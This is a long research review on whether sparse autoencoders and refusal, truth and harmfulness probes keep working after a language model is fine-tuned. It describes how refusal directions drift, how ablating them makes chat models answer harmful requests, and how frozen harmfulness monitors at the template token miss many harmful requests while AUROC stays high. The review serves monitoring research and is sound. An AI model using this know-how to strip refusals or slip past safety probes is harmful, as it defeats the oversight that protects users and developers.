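SAEs trained on a base model usually still work after fine-tuning. Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that they also reconstruct the activations of chat models built from the base model. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the test on six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models at three depths, using SAEs with 65,536 features, 100 of them active per token. Switching the base model's input from ordinary web text to chat conversations raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%, more than the further 2% to 3% added by switching to the chat model. Neither change had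 much effect in the Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's base models had already been trained on many conversations.

*DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a similar result for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. SAEs from the base version worked on the instruction-tuned version at all six layers tested except the deepest, which is consistent with the depth profiles above. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) already relied on this kind of transfer. It applied an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the base model of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to post-trained versions to study how narrow fine-tuning can make a model misbehave broadly.

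This is good evidence against a large rotation in the middle layers, but weaker evidence that any particular probe still works after fine-tuning. Reconstruction error, like CKA, depends mainly on the directions with the most variance, so an SAE can reconstruct almost all of an activation while missing a small component that a safety probe uses.

### The features may stay while their use changes

Kissane and colleagues attributed the transfer to the similarity of base and chat activations. Galichin and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete. They ran base and chat models on identical tokens and found that 13% to 17% of the activation pairs, depending on depth, had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The base SAE still reconstructed the chat activations in these pairs reasonably well. Its squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so it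 captured something about the chat model that the base activation lacked.

Galichin and colleagues also compared which features were active in the two models. The number active in both, divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features per token in each model, the two models shared between 18 and 67. The researchers call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning keeps the old dictionary but changes when each feature activates.

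Their selection of tokens makes the case look stronger than it is. They kept only the pairs with a large distance between the models, which makes the first ratio smaller. The second ratio needs a baseline too, because TopK keeps exactly 100 features and a slight movement in any direction can replace one feature with another. To show that fine-tuning reassigns features, one would have to compare its effect with that of a random displacement of the same size.

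The same caution applies to Chopra's main result. In the fine-tuned Gemma models, raw activations at layer 22 kept a cosine of at least 0.96, but the cosine between the SAE's feature scores fell to 0.56 for sentence reasoning and about 0.71 for mathematics and for refusals. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning substantially rewrote the features and that the raw similarity hides this. But an SAE removes a shared offset and then applies thresholds, and both steps make the difference look larger. In the example above, a shared vector alone raised the cosine from 0.6 to 0.96.

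Galichin and colleagues' strongest evidence is on refusal, because there they intervened on the model. In Gemma-2-2B, they looked for the SAE features that responded more to harmful requests than to harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Only 5 of the top 64 features were the same. They then combined each set of 64 into the direction closest to the chat model's own refusal direction. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's features cut it only to about 70%. Adding the chat model's version to harmless requests made the model refuse about half of them, and adding the base model's version had almost no effect.

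So features that existed in the base dictionary can control refusal in the chat model. They may not fully account for it, since the direction built from the chat model's features had a cosine of 0.51 with the true refusal direction, which leaves about three quarters of that direction's squared length unexplained. The two models also received differently formatted prompts because base models have no chat template, so some of the 59 features that differed may reflect the format.

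If feature drift is right, a rotation may not be enough to realign the activations. Suppose a previously inactive feature now activates on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. This produces a class-conditional shift, which no rotation can reverse. The dictionary would look intact, and CKA on ordinary text would be close to 1. A harmfulness probe could even improve, depending on the direction of the shift.

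### Looking for features that only one model has

An SAE trained on the base model can't represent a concept that only the chat model has. Crosscoders can. A crosscoder learns one set of feature scores f_j for both models but gives each feature two directions, one per model:

x_base ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j^base + b^base
x_chat ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j^chat + b^chat

A crosscoder gives each feature one direction in the base model and another in the chat model. If the base direction has a length close to zero, the feature appears to be new in the chat model. Because the two directions are separate, a crosscoder works equally well whether or not fine-tuning has rotated the activations. A feature that counts as shared may therefore point in different directions in the two models, and a frozen probe could fail on it.

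Early crosscoders found many chat-only features, but *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that most of them were artefacts of the training method. Their L1 penalty discourages large feature scores and long directions. It can shrink a base direction to zero even when the feature is present in the base model. It can also cause other features to represent the base model's version of a concept, so that one concept appears as two unrelated ones. Replacing the penalty with a TopK-style rule largely avoids the problem.

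An opposite bias may cause crosscoders to miss truly new features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that a crosscoder has to reconstruct both models at once, so a feature that helps with both reduces the training loss more than one that helps with a single model. Crosscoder counts don't yet give a dependable estimate of how much of a chat model's representation is new, although the correction of the early results favours the view that fine-tuning mostly reuses what was already there.

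### What a real rotation looks like

Models trained separately from different random starting weights show what happens when activations rotate. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a study by an independent researcher, covers nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model with 512-dimensional activations. The copies differ only in their random seed. From the second block onwards, an SAE trained on one copy had negative explained variance on average when applied to the others, which is worse than predicting the mean activation every time. After a Procrustes rotation, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

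The fitted rotations looked random. For an orthogonal matrix R in d dimensions,

‖R − I‖_F² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so the distance from the identity should be about √(2d), or 32 for d = 512. The average over the Pythia pairs was 31.99. The distribution of rotation angles also matched that of uniformly random rotations almost perfectly.

This shows that the copies use unrelated coordinate systems, but not that their activations match once the coordinates are aligned. Two unrelated clouds of points, each in a random orientation, would also yield a random-looking R. The recovery in explained variance is better evidence of a match, but in the same study an SAE also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Good reconstruction may therefore require little more than a cloud of the right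 overall shape. This also weakens the argument from base-to-chat transfer, which rules out a large rotation but is only modest evidence that individual features keep their meaning.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) avoids this problem by testing whether individual sentences match. It used models trained separately, each on a single language, and searched for a sentence's translation among the other model's activations. The search succeeded 0.2% of the time without alignment and 88.7% of the time after a single rotation. The rotation removed 69% of the squared error, while a general linear map with a shift removed 81%. The rotation was still better at finding the right translation, because the general map reduced the error partly by stretching some axes and shrinking others, which changed the angles between sentences.

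Rotation therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the difference between separately trained models. If fine-tuning rotated activations anywhere near this much, old SAEs would fail on new checkpoints, and the cosine between old and new activations would be close to zero, apart from any shared offset. Neither happens in the fine-tuned models above.

### Why a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's coordinates

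The difference comes from the starting weights. QuaRot shows that rotating the whole residual stream need not change a model's answers, so a transformer has little or no preferred orientation. The initial weights are independent random numbers, equally likely to fall in any orientation, and training then builds on the orientation the seed gave. Some details of training, such as Adam's separate step size for each weight, treat the coordinates individually, but the Pythia results suggest that these details don't pull different seeds towards a common orientation.

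A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights, so at the first step R is exactly the identity. Nothing in the loss pushes the weights towards the large, coordinated change that a different orientation requires. A random rotation changes a matrix by about √2, or 141%, of its norm, and turning every direction by 10 degrees changes it by 17%. By comparison, the changes that full fine-tuning made to the down projection in *PEFT-Arena* moved its outputs by 3.4%.

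Shared starting weights don't guarantee that activations stay aligned if training continues for long enough. *Features of SAEs are universal* includes one comparison within a single training run, between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a Pythia-70m model. At layer 3, an SAE trained on one checkpoint had an explained variance of −0.86 on the other. A rotation raised this to 0.73, compared with 0.91 on the SAE's own checkpoint. The fitted rotation was a distance of 16.8 from the identity matrix, which would be a turn of about 44 degrees if it turned every direction equally.

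The researcher calls this the most doubtful result in the study because it comes from one seed, one layer and one pair of checkpoints. Step 3,000 is also only 2% of the way through the run, when the model still had most of its learning to do. A few thousand steps of instruction tuning at a low learning rate should rotate the activations far less. Extended pretraining on a large new corpus falls between these two cases and could plausibly cause a large rotation.

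## Do the directions for refusal, harmfulness and truth move?

Fine-tuning mostly preserves the coordinate system of a model's representations, but a measure of overall similarity can miss a change along the one direction that a monitor uses. Some researchers therefore compare individual directions across checkpoints. They find that truth directions carry over from a base model to its chat version with little loss. Refusal directions change more, and a base model's refusal direction often fails to control refusal in the chat model.

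### How researchers compute a refusal direction and its drift

A refusal direction is usually the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, at a chosen layer and token:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that this vector can control a chat model's behaviour. Adding r to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. Removing each activation's component along r makes the model answer harmful ones:

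h ← h − (r̂ · h) r̂

r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Researchers measure drift by recomputing r on the fine-tuned model and taking the cosine similarity between the new r and the old one.

The name "refusal direction" can mislead, because researchers calculate it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, whether or not the model refuses them. Just before a chat model answers, its activations may reflect both that the request is harmful and that the model is about to refuse. A base model refuses much less often, so its "refusal direction" may mostly represent harmfulness. The representations of harmfulness and refusal can also separate during fine-tuning, as they did in Cao and colleagues' models.

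### What a given cosine means

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine close to 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. By that measure, a cosine of 0.1 is far above chance. But real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which makes chance cosines larger. If the effective number of dimensions is 50, the standard deviation is about 0.14.

A cosine similarity far above chance can still mean a large rotation. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, 0.7 to 46 degrees and 0.5 to 60 degrees.

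A cosine of 1 is often an unrealistic standard too, because each direction is an estimate from a limited number of requests. Suppose the true class means are a distance g apart, and each class has a total variance of V, summed over all coordinates. If we estimate the direction twice in the same model, each time with n new requests per class, the expected cosine between the two estimates is roughly

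g² / (g² + 2V/n)

If V is 16 times g², the two estimates have a cosine of about 0.5 with 32 requests per class, 0.80 with 128 and 0.89 with 256. So a researcher who used 32 new requests per class for the second checkpoint could find a cosine of about 0.5 even if the model had not changed.

Running the same requests through both checkpoints avoids this problem, since an unchanged model then scores exactly 1. The comparison within one model still helps to judge the size of a drift. If a new set of requests moves the direction as far as fine-tuning did, the drift from fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model represents refusal differently.

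The refusal direction also depends on the kind of request. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed eleven refusal directions in Gemma-2-9B-it, each from a different category of request, such as hate speech, professional advice or questions too vague to answer. Typical cosines between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of the eleven to the activations had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more of the harmful requests but also more of the harmless ones.

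Geometry may explain part of this. If eleven directions all have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, each has a cosine of 0.74 with their average, so adding any of them also pushes the model along that average direction. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a core of refusal features shared across the categories, plus others specific to a category or style. However, some of the overlap may come from the method, because most of the directions were computed with the same pool of harmless requests.

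### Drift during fine-tuning

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked the refusal direction while fine-tuning the chat versions of LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B for ten epochs (passes through the training data). They trained LoRA adapters on about 6,700 reasoning examples and 10,000 everyday dialogues, and recomputed the direction at each layer from the final token of the request. The direction drifted in all three models, and it drifted most in the first epoch. The drift tended to increase with depth in the LLaMA models. In Qwen2 it was greatest in the middle layers but also strong in the deeper ones.

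The models also became much less safe, although the training data contained no deliberate attacks. Averaged over six sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks, the attack success rate rose from 6% to 61% in LLaMA2, from 6% to 71% in LLaMA3 and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2. Du, Fan and colleagues suspect that the drift helped cause the increase. They do not compare their cosines with a second estimate from the same checkpoint, so it is easier to tell which layers and epochs drifted more than to judge how large the drift was.

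Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, track several refusal directions at once. They model refusal as a cone, the set of all sums of k directions with non-negative weights. Let the columns of B_0 be perpendicular unit vectors that span the cone's directions in the original model, and let B_t be the same for a fine-tuned checkpoint. They use two measures:

strength = ‖B_0ᵀ h‖
drift = 1 − ‖B_0ᵀ B_t‖_* / k

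The first measures how strongly a harmful request still activates the old directions, which is close to what a frozen probe measures. The second measures how far the subspace spanned by newly computed directions differs from the one spanned by the old directions, calculated as 1 minus the average cosine of the principal angles between them.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples reduced refusal strength and increased drift, and attacks succeeded more often. The part of the training update that lay along the old refusal directions also grew. Asif and Amiri call this interference between the task and safety. But the task in this experiment was to comply with harmful requests, so we would expect the update to act on refusal.

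### Different training objectives, different directions

The refusal direction also depends on how developers teach a model to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fully fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. The methods were ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and ORPO, a preference method that trains the model to favour a chosen answer over a rejected one.

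In all three model families, each training method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and no two methods produced the same direction. The supervised and preference-trained directions were closer to each other than either was to the reasoning-trained direction. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the supervised and preference-trained directions fell from 0.8 in the middle layers to 0.72 in the late layers.

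Nguyen and colleagues also tested how stable the directions were within each model by resampling their 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests. In Gemma, the resampled directions had cosines above 0.9, so a cosine of 0.72 between two training methods probably reflects a real difference. In the early and middle layers of the post-trained Qwen models, resampling alone lowered the cosine to between 0.7 and 0.8, so a cosine of 0.72 there would be much weaker evidence of a real difference.

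The comparison does not isolate the training objective as cleanly as Nguyen and colleagues suggest. Preference training used 11,179 prompts, while supervised training used 20,000. After reasoning-augmented training, Gemma and Qwen also wrote out their reasoning before every answer, even to harmless questions. They were therefore about to reason at the end of the prompt, while the other versions were about to answer or refuse. That difference alone could change a direction measured at that point. But Llama showed the same ordering of methods, even though its reasoning-trained version often refused direct harmful requests without visible reasoning.

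Models with similar directions could still behave differently. Gemma's supervised and preference-trained versions had the closest pair of directions. Yet jailbreak prompts from one benchmark succeeded 31% of the time against the supervised version and never against the preference-trained one. On another benchmark, the rates were 44% and 3%.

The direction's length also changed. Nguyen and colleagues measured it as the distance between the class means divided by the average activation length. Under supervised and preference training, this ratio peaked in layers 22 to 27 of Llama and 22 to 30 of Qwen, then declined. Under reasoning-augmented training, it rose gradually through the network. A layer that works well for a monitor under one training method may therefore work poorly under another, even if the direction has hardly turned.

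### Truth directions transfer from base to chat models

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether directions found in a base model still work after post-training, in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. For truth, they used the difference between the model's mean activations on true statements and on false ones, such as "The city of Paris is in China". They built each probe from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The table gives the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B.

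| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Base probe on Instruct model | Instruct model's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1% | 95.9% | 94.7% |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2% | 98.9% | 95.2% |
| Inventors' home countries | 92.7% | 92.2% | 88.7% |
| Classes of animals | 97.2% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 95.1% | 96.2% |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 80.9% | 82.5% |

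On average, the frozen base probe scored 93.2% on the Instruct model, compared with 92.7% for the Instruct model's own probe. Results were similar for a supervised version of Llama and for Mistral-7B-Instruct. A frozen probe can outperform a new one because neither is the best possible linear probe, and both are tested on a type of statement that was not in their training data.

Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also switched the post-trained models' answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as their own directions did. The effects differed by at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete switch.

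### Base refusal directions mostly lose control

Du, Li and colleagues ran a similar intervention for refusal. They computed each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then added or removed it while the models answered 100 new requests of each kind. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't". Without intervention, the post-trained models refused at most 3% of the harmless requests.

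| Post-trained model | Harmful requests refused, no intervention | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless requests refused, own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised only | 99% | 79% | 99% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B-Chat | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

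Removing the base direction barely affected refusals in Llama-Instruct and Gemma. In Qwen, it cut refusals from 85% to 13%, which is most of the reduction achieved by removing Qwen's own direction. Du, Li and colleagues play down this exception. The base direction also made the supervised Llama refuse 85% of harmless requests.

Removing the direction is a fairer test of whether it has rotated than adding it, because removal depends only on where the vector points, while the effect of adding it also depends on its length. A base model that separates the two kinds of request less strongly will yield a shorter vector, which may be too weak to trigger refusals even if it points the right way.

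In Llama, the low cosine between the base model's refusal direction and those of the other two models may also partly reflect differences in token position and prompt format. Du, Li and colleagues used the most effective token position for each model, which was the fourth token from the end in the base model, the second from the end in the supervised model and the last in the Instruct model. They also gave the base model a simpler prompt format. In Gemma, both directions came from the last token, and the base direction still transferred poorly, so token position cannot explain the whole result.

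The supervised Llama's direction worked better on the Instruct model, where removing it cut refusals from 98% to 36%. Different developers trained these two models separately from the same base. Separate post-training runs thus seem to have produced partly similar refusal directions, which the base direction resembled much less.

Refusal may differ from truth because models are trained to refuse during post-training, whereas they learn to tell true statements from false ones mostly in pretraining. Consistent with this, Galichin and colleagues found that refusal in a chat model relies on different features from those that respond to harmful requests in the base model.

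But these refusal experiments only test whether a direction controls the model's behavior. A direction that no longer triggers refusals might still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which is enough for monitoring. Tests of frozen harmfulness probes on 138 fine-tuned models measure this separation directly.

### Which attention heads carry truth

Truth-related structure also seems to survive fine-tuning in a model's attention heads, the parallel units within each attention module. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained one linear probe per head, using the head's output to tell whether an answer fitted the text or image provided. They used the probe's accuracy as the head's Truth Score, then checked whether the same heads scored well in related models.

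The head scores of language models and their image-reading descendants had correlations of 0.77 to 0.98. When Choi and colleagues probed Vicuna-7B and its LLaVA descendants with different datasets, the correlations were still 0.51 to 0.64. The correlation between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B was only 0.04 to 0.08. This is unsurprising because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 12 in one independently trained model to do the same job as head 12 in another.

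This evidence is about which heads carry the information, not the direction that encodes it within them. Choi and colleagues trained new probes for every model, so a head could keep the same probe score even if its output had rotated completely. Their results suggest that a new probe can be fitted to the same heads, but not that the old probe would still work there.

The paper attributes the inheritance to small weight changes. The average difference in attention-head weights was about 0.03 between Vicuna and its descendants, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. It also reports that the changes are concentrated in the early layers, while 80% of the top 20 heads in LLaVA-1.5 are in layers 10 to 31. But those layers make up 69% of the network, so 20 heads chosen at random would give a similar figure.

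### The case against a safety subspace

The drift studies assume that safety corresponds to a few directions that researchers can find and track. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, based on experiments with five Llama and Qwen models. They computed the strongest singular directions of the weight change between each base model and its aligned version. They then fine-tuned the aligned models further, on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions.

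The directions captured the same share of the harmful updates as of the useful ones, whereas directions specific to safety should have captured more of the harmful ones. They also made both kinds of update more effective than random directions did, and removing them from a mixed update reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are directions of general learning.

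They also compared activations on mathematics problems with activations on two sets of harmful prompts. For each set of prompts, they found the principal directions that account for a given share of the activations' total squared length, then measured how much the subspaces spanned by these directions overlapped. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems. They conclude from this and the weight experiments that safety is not linearly separable.

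That conclusion does not follow for activations. Subspace overlap measures whether two sets of activations vary most in the same directions, while a probe depends on the directions in which the classes differ. In the earlier two-dimensional example, both clouds vary most vertically, so their leading subspaces overlap completely, yet a linear probe separates them almost perfectly. Cao and colleagues' probes also separated their classes almost perfectly in real chat models.

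The objection is stronger against the idea that one direction contains a model's safety and nothing else. If the weight changes that make a model safe also make it useful, a developer can't protect or remove one without affecting the other. Joad and colleagues found a compatible result in activations. When they removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals nearly disappeared, but models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories such as unanswerable or incomplete questions. A cosine similarity for "the refusal direction" therefore applies only to the mixture of requests used to find that direction, and the directions for other kinds of refusal may have moved differently.

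### Training that holds safety directions in place

Du, Fan and colleagues tested their suspicion about drift by restraining it. Their method, ProCon, adds a penalty to the training loss whenever an activation's component along the old refusal direction changes:

loss = task loss + α Σ_ℓ Σ_j | r̂_ℓ · x_ℓj − r̂_ℓ · x_ℓj^old |

Here x_ℓj is the activation at layer ℓ for token j of the training answer. A light penalty (α of 0.1 or 0.2) preserved the gains on the new task but gave limited protection. Strengthening it (α of 1 or 2) improved protection but reduced those gains. Since most drift occurred early, they also tried a strong penalty only during a warm-up stage, before ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the average attack success rate, then accuracy on the new reasoning task.

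| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Light penalty throughout | Strong warm-up | Warm-up plus 1,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 6% / 42% | 61% / 66% | 29% / 66% | 20% / 66% | 13% / 67% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 6% / 74% | 71% / 77% | 63% / 76% | 38% / 77% | 9% / 76% |
| Qwen2-7B | 19% / 63% | 69% / 75% | 36% / 75% | 34% / 76% | 18% / 76% |

The main drawback of the warm-up is longer training, with about four extra epochs for the LLaMA models and sixteen for Qwen2, or half as many with the safety examples. Those examples account for some of the benefit, since adding them to ordinary fine-tuning without any penalty cut LLaMA2's attack success rate from 61% to 35%.

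ProCon also reduced the measured drift, which supports the idea that drift contributes to the loss of safety but doesn't prove it. The penalty applies at every layer and answer token, so it restrains the activations in general, and this broader restraint could be what preserves safety. Comparing it with an equally strong penalty along random directions would help to separate the two explanations.

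The penalty is useful for a monitor because it discourages changes in r̂ · x, the score of a frozen probe with direction r. But it applies to the answers in the training data, which are mostly harmless, while a monitor may read the last token of a harmful request. The safety examples reduce this mismatch, but nothing constrains the scores after the warm-up.

*RefusalGuard* leaves all the original weights frozen. It trains small modules that edit the activations at selected layers, and penalises the part of each edit that lies within the refusal subspace:

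penalty = λ ‖P (h_edited − h)‖², with P = B_0 B_0ᵀ

Asif and Amiri tested RefusalGuard by fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 69% to 75% of the time on three benchmarks after fine-tuning with LoRA, but at most 2% of the time with RefusalGuard. RefusalGuard's penalty seems to matter, because a similar editing method without it damaged the refusal directions much as LoRA did.

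This protection lowered accuracy. Llama scored 67% on grade-school mathematics, against 76% after LoRA training, and 6.5 points lower on each of two other tests. Gemma-2-9B lost between 6 and 10 points. These losses fit Ponkshe and colleagues' argument that safety and general ability share directions, although ProCon's small losses on its reasoning task suggest that the trade-off depends heavily on the method.

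Neither paper reports whether frozen probes stay accurate under these constraints. RefusalGuard penalises only the edit itself, at the layer where it occurs. Later layers can convert an edit orthogonal to the protected directions into movement along them, so a monitor's scores at those layers could still change.

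## Does a harmfulness probe still work after ordinary fine-tuning?

Cao and colleagues applied frozen harmfulness probes to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Probes that read the last token of the request separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in every fine-tuned model. Probes that read the last token of the chat template, just before the answer, typically lost more than half of their separation in models that had become more willing to answer harmful requests.

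### Harmless training data, weaker refusals

The eight models come from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families and have 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each one with LoRA on five harmless datasets, three times per dataset with different random seeds. Three are instruction datasets (Alpaca and Dolly for general requests, Code-Alpaca for programming), and two are task datasets (GSM8K for school mathematics, MedQA for medical exam questions). Each run used only 1,600 examples. The LoRA runs produced 120 models, and full fine-tuning of two of the chat models on the instruction datasets added 18 more. Not counting repeated seeds, there are 46 combinations of model, dataset and training method.

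A language model then labeled each model's answers to the 288 held-out harmful requests, and a second one checked the labels. Cao and colleagues count refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests a model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 models. These included most of the instruction-trained models, but the only task-trained ones were versions of OLMo-2-13B trained on GSM8K. The highest compliance rate was 91.7%, in a Ministral-8B trained on Code-Alpaca.

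### What the two tokens encode

The model has read the whole request by the time it reaches either token, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that the activations cluster differently at the two positions (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025). At the last token of the request, the activations for harmful requests were close together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the last token of the template, the activations clustered by the model's response, so those for harmful requests it accepted were closer to those for harmless requests.

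The researchers also computed one direction at the request token and another at the template token. They took harmless requests, appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, and added each direction to the activations. The direction from the request token changed the model's reply from "No" to "Certainly", while the direction from the template token mostly left it at "No". Zhao, Huang and colleagues conclude that the first direction represents harmfulness and the second represents refusal. The first result is more convincing, because the refusal direction could directly favour the word "No", whatever the model would otherwise have answered.

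### At the last token of the request

At this token, the frozen probes had an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in all 138 fine-tuned models. With their old thresholds, they still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly, and retention ranged from 0.97 to 1.13. Retention was unrelated to how much harmful compliance had risen. In the Ministral model that answered 91.7% of the harmful requests, the frozen probe had 1.03 times its original separation.

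The activations had nevertheless moved. The median distance they moved was 0.54 times the gap between the two class means in the models with weakened refusal, compared with 0.31 times in the others. In one fully fine-tuned Llama model, it was 1.5 times the gap. Since the classes stayed separated and the original threshold still worked, the movement must have been mostly at right angles to the probe's direction.

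### At the last token before the answer

At the template's last token, the median retention was 0.38 in models whose refusal had weakened and 0.87 in models whose refusal had not. In the weakened models, the old threshold never flagged a harmless request, but at this token it missed a median of 39% of the harmful ones, compared with at most 3% at the request token.

The average score for harmless requests stayed the same, but the average for harmful requests fell, leaving 53% of the original gap between them. With equal numbers of both classes, logistic regression usually puts its default threshold about halfway between the original averages. The harmful average had therefore fallen almost to the threshold, which explains why the probe missed so many harmful requests.

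The spread of the scores also grew by a factor of 1.30. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives 0.41, close to the median retention of 0.38. If the two classes began with the same spread and the harmless one did not change, the spread of the harmful scores must have grown by about half. Some harmful requests therefore drifted much further than others.

AUROC stayed at or above 0.981 even when the monitor missed two in five harmful requests, so an operator who tracked only AUROC would have seen little wrong.

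Some change at the template token is to be expected, because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce particular answers, and the model computes the first word of each answer from the activation at this token. To measure this general effect, Cao and colleagues also froze a probe for whether a request was long or short. At the request token, the probe kept almost all of its separation. At the template token, it kept only 0.72 of its separation in models where refusal had held and 0.58 in models where refusal had weakened. Fine-tuning therefore disturbs the representation at the template token even for a property unrelated to safety.

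The harmfulness probe tracked refusal much more closely than the length probe did. For each of the eight chat models, every fine-tuned version with weakened refusal retained less harmfulness separation than every version without it. The same was true of the length probe's separation for only two of the eight. Across all 138 models, the rank correlation between the rise in compliance and the retained harmfulness separation was −0.87.

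But absolute retention levels aren't comparable across chat models. Five Gemma versions had retention of only 0.42 to 0.50, although their compliance had risen by at most 8 points, while Qwen3-32B versions with weakened refusal had retention of 0.57 to 0.76. A developer can use retention to rank updates to one model, but not to set a common limit for all models.

The loss also appeared early in training. Among the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal and had their checkpoints examined, median retention had dropped to 0.50 by step 25 of 200 and finished at 0.45. Compliance had risen by a median of 9 points by step 25, compared with 22 by the end. A monitor at this token can therefore lose much of its margin within 200 training examples, before most of the change in behaviour is visible.

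### Following one request

The table shows the scores for three harmful requests, including one for the best tools for scraping email addresses, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after training on Alpaca. On this scale, the original model's average harmless request scores 0 and its average harmful request scores 1.

| Request | Score at request token | Score at template token | Response after training |
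|---|---|---|---|
| List tools for scraping email addresses | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.01 | lists the tools |
| Explain how to steal personal information for fraud | 1.23 → 1.37 | 0.97 → 0.99 | refuses |
| Explain how to grow antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.30 | warns against it and declines |

Before the update, a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would have caught the scraping request at either token. After the update, it would still catch the request at the first token, where the score is 0.90. At the template token, the request now scores about the same as an average harmless request, and the model answers it.

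The model still declined the bacteria request despite its low score, so a low score doesn't guarantee compliance. After training on GSM8K instead of Alpaca, the same Llama model still refused the bank-robbery request, and the request's score at the template token stayed at 1.01.

The same pattern holds on average. In the models with weakened refusal, the harmful requests that a model answered had a median score of 0.39 at the template token, compared with 0.62 for those it still refused. The answered requests still scored 0.95 at the request token.

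The original model's scores at the template token hardly predicted which requests a fine-tuned model would answer, with an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.68 across the eight chat models. This suggests that the answered requests had not simply been borderline from the start. The fine-tuned model's scores predicted this much better, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.96. A monitor at this token is therefore most likely to miss the requests that the model now answers, which are the ones that matter most.

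### Why a rotation does not explain the loss

The activations for harmful requests drift while those for harmless ones stay in place, which fits a class-conditional shift. But the average scores alone can't rule out a rotation. If the activations at the template token rotated around the harmless mean, the average harmless score would not change, but the harmful mean would turn away from the probe's direction and its score would fall.

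The probe on the request token lost no performance, which is one argument against a rotation. Rotating the layer's whole activation space would have turned the directions that both probes use. A rotation could have left the request probe unaffected only if it was confined to directions which that probe hardly uses, or if it affected only the template token.

Refitting the probe is a more direct test, because a refit probe should recover all of the separation after a rotation. The table gives the median retention for several probes, including the frozen probe on other sets of requests.

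| Probe or requests | Request token, refusal weakened | Request token, refusal held | Template token, refusal weakened | Template token, refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refit linear | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Frozen linear, matched XSTest prompts | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Frozen linear, requests from new sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

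The refit probe reached only 0.67 at the template token where refusal had weakened. Neither a rotation nor any other invertible linear map applied to both classes would cause such a loss.

Cao and colleagues penalised large weights when fitting their probes, so a refit probe may achieve somewhat less separation than the best possible probe. But the same procedure recovered all of the separation at the request token, and 95% at the template token where refusal had held. The fitting method is therefore unlikely to explain most of the shortfall.

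The frozen probe lost 0.62 of the original separation, and refitting recovered 0.29, a little under half of the loss. That part came from information that had moved to directions the old probe didn't use, where a new linear probe could find it. The new probe could not recover the other 0.33. These figures are differences between medians, so the split is approximate and may vary from model to model.

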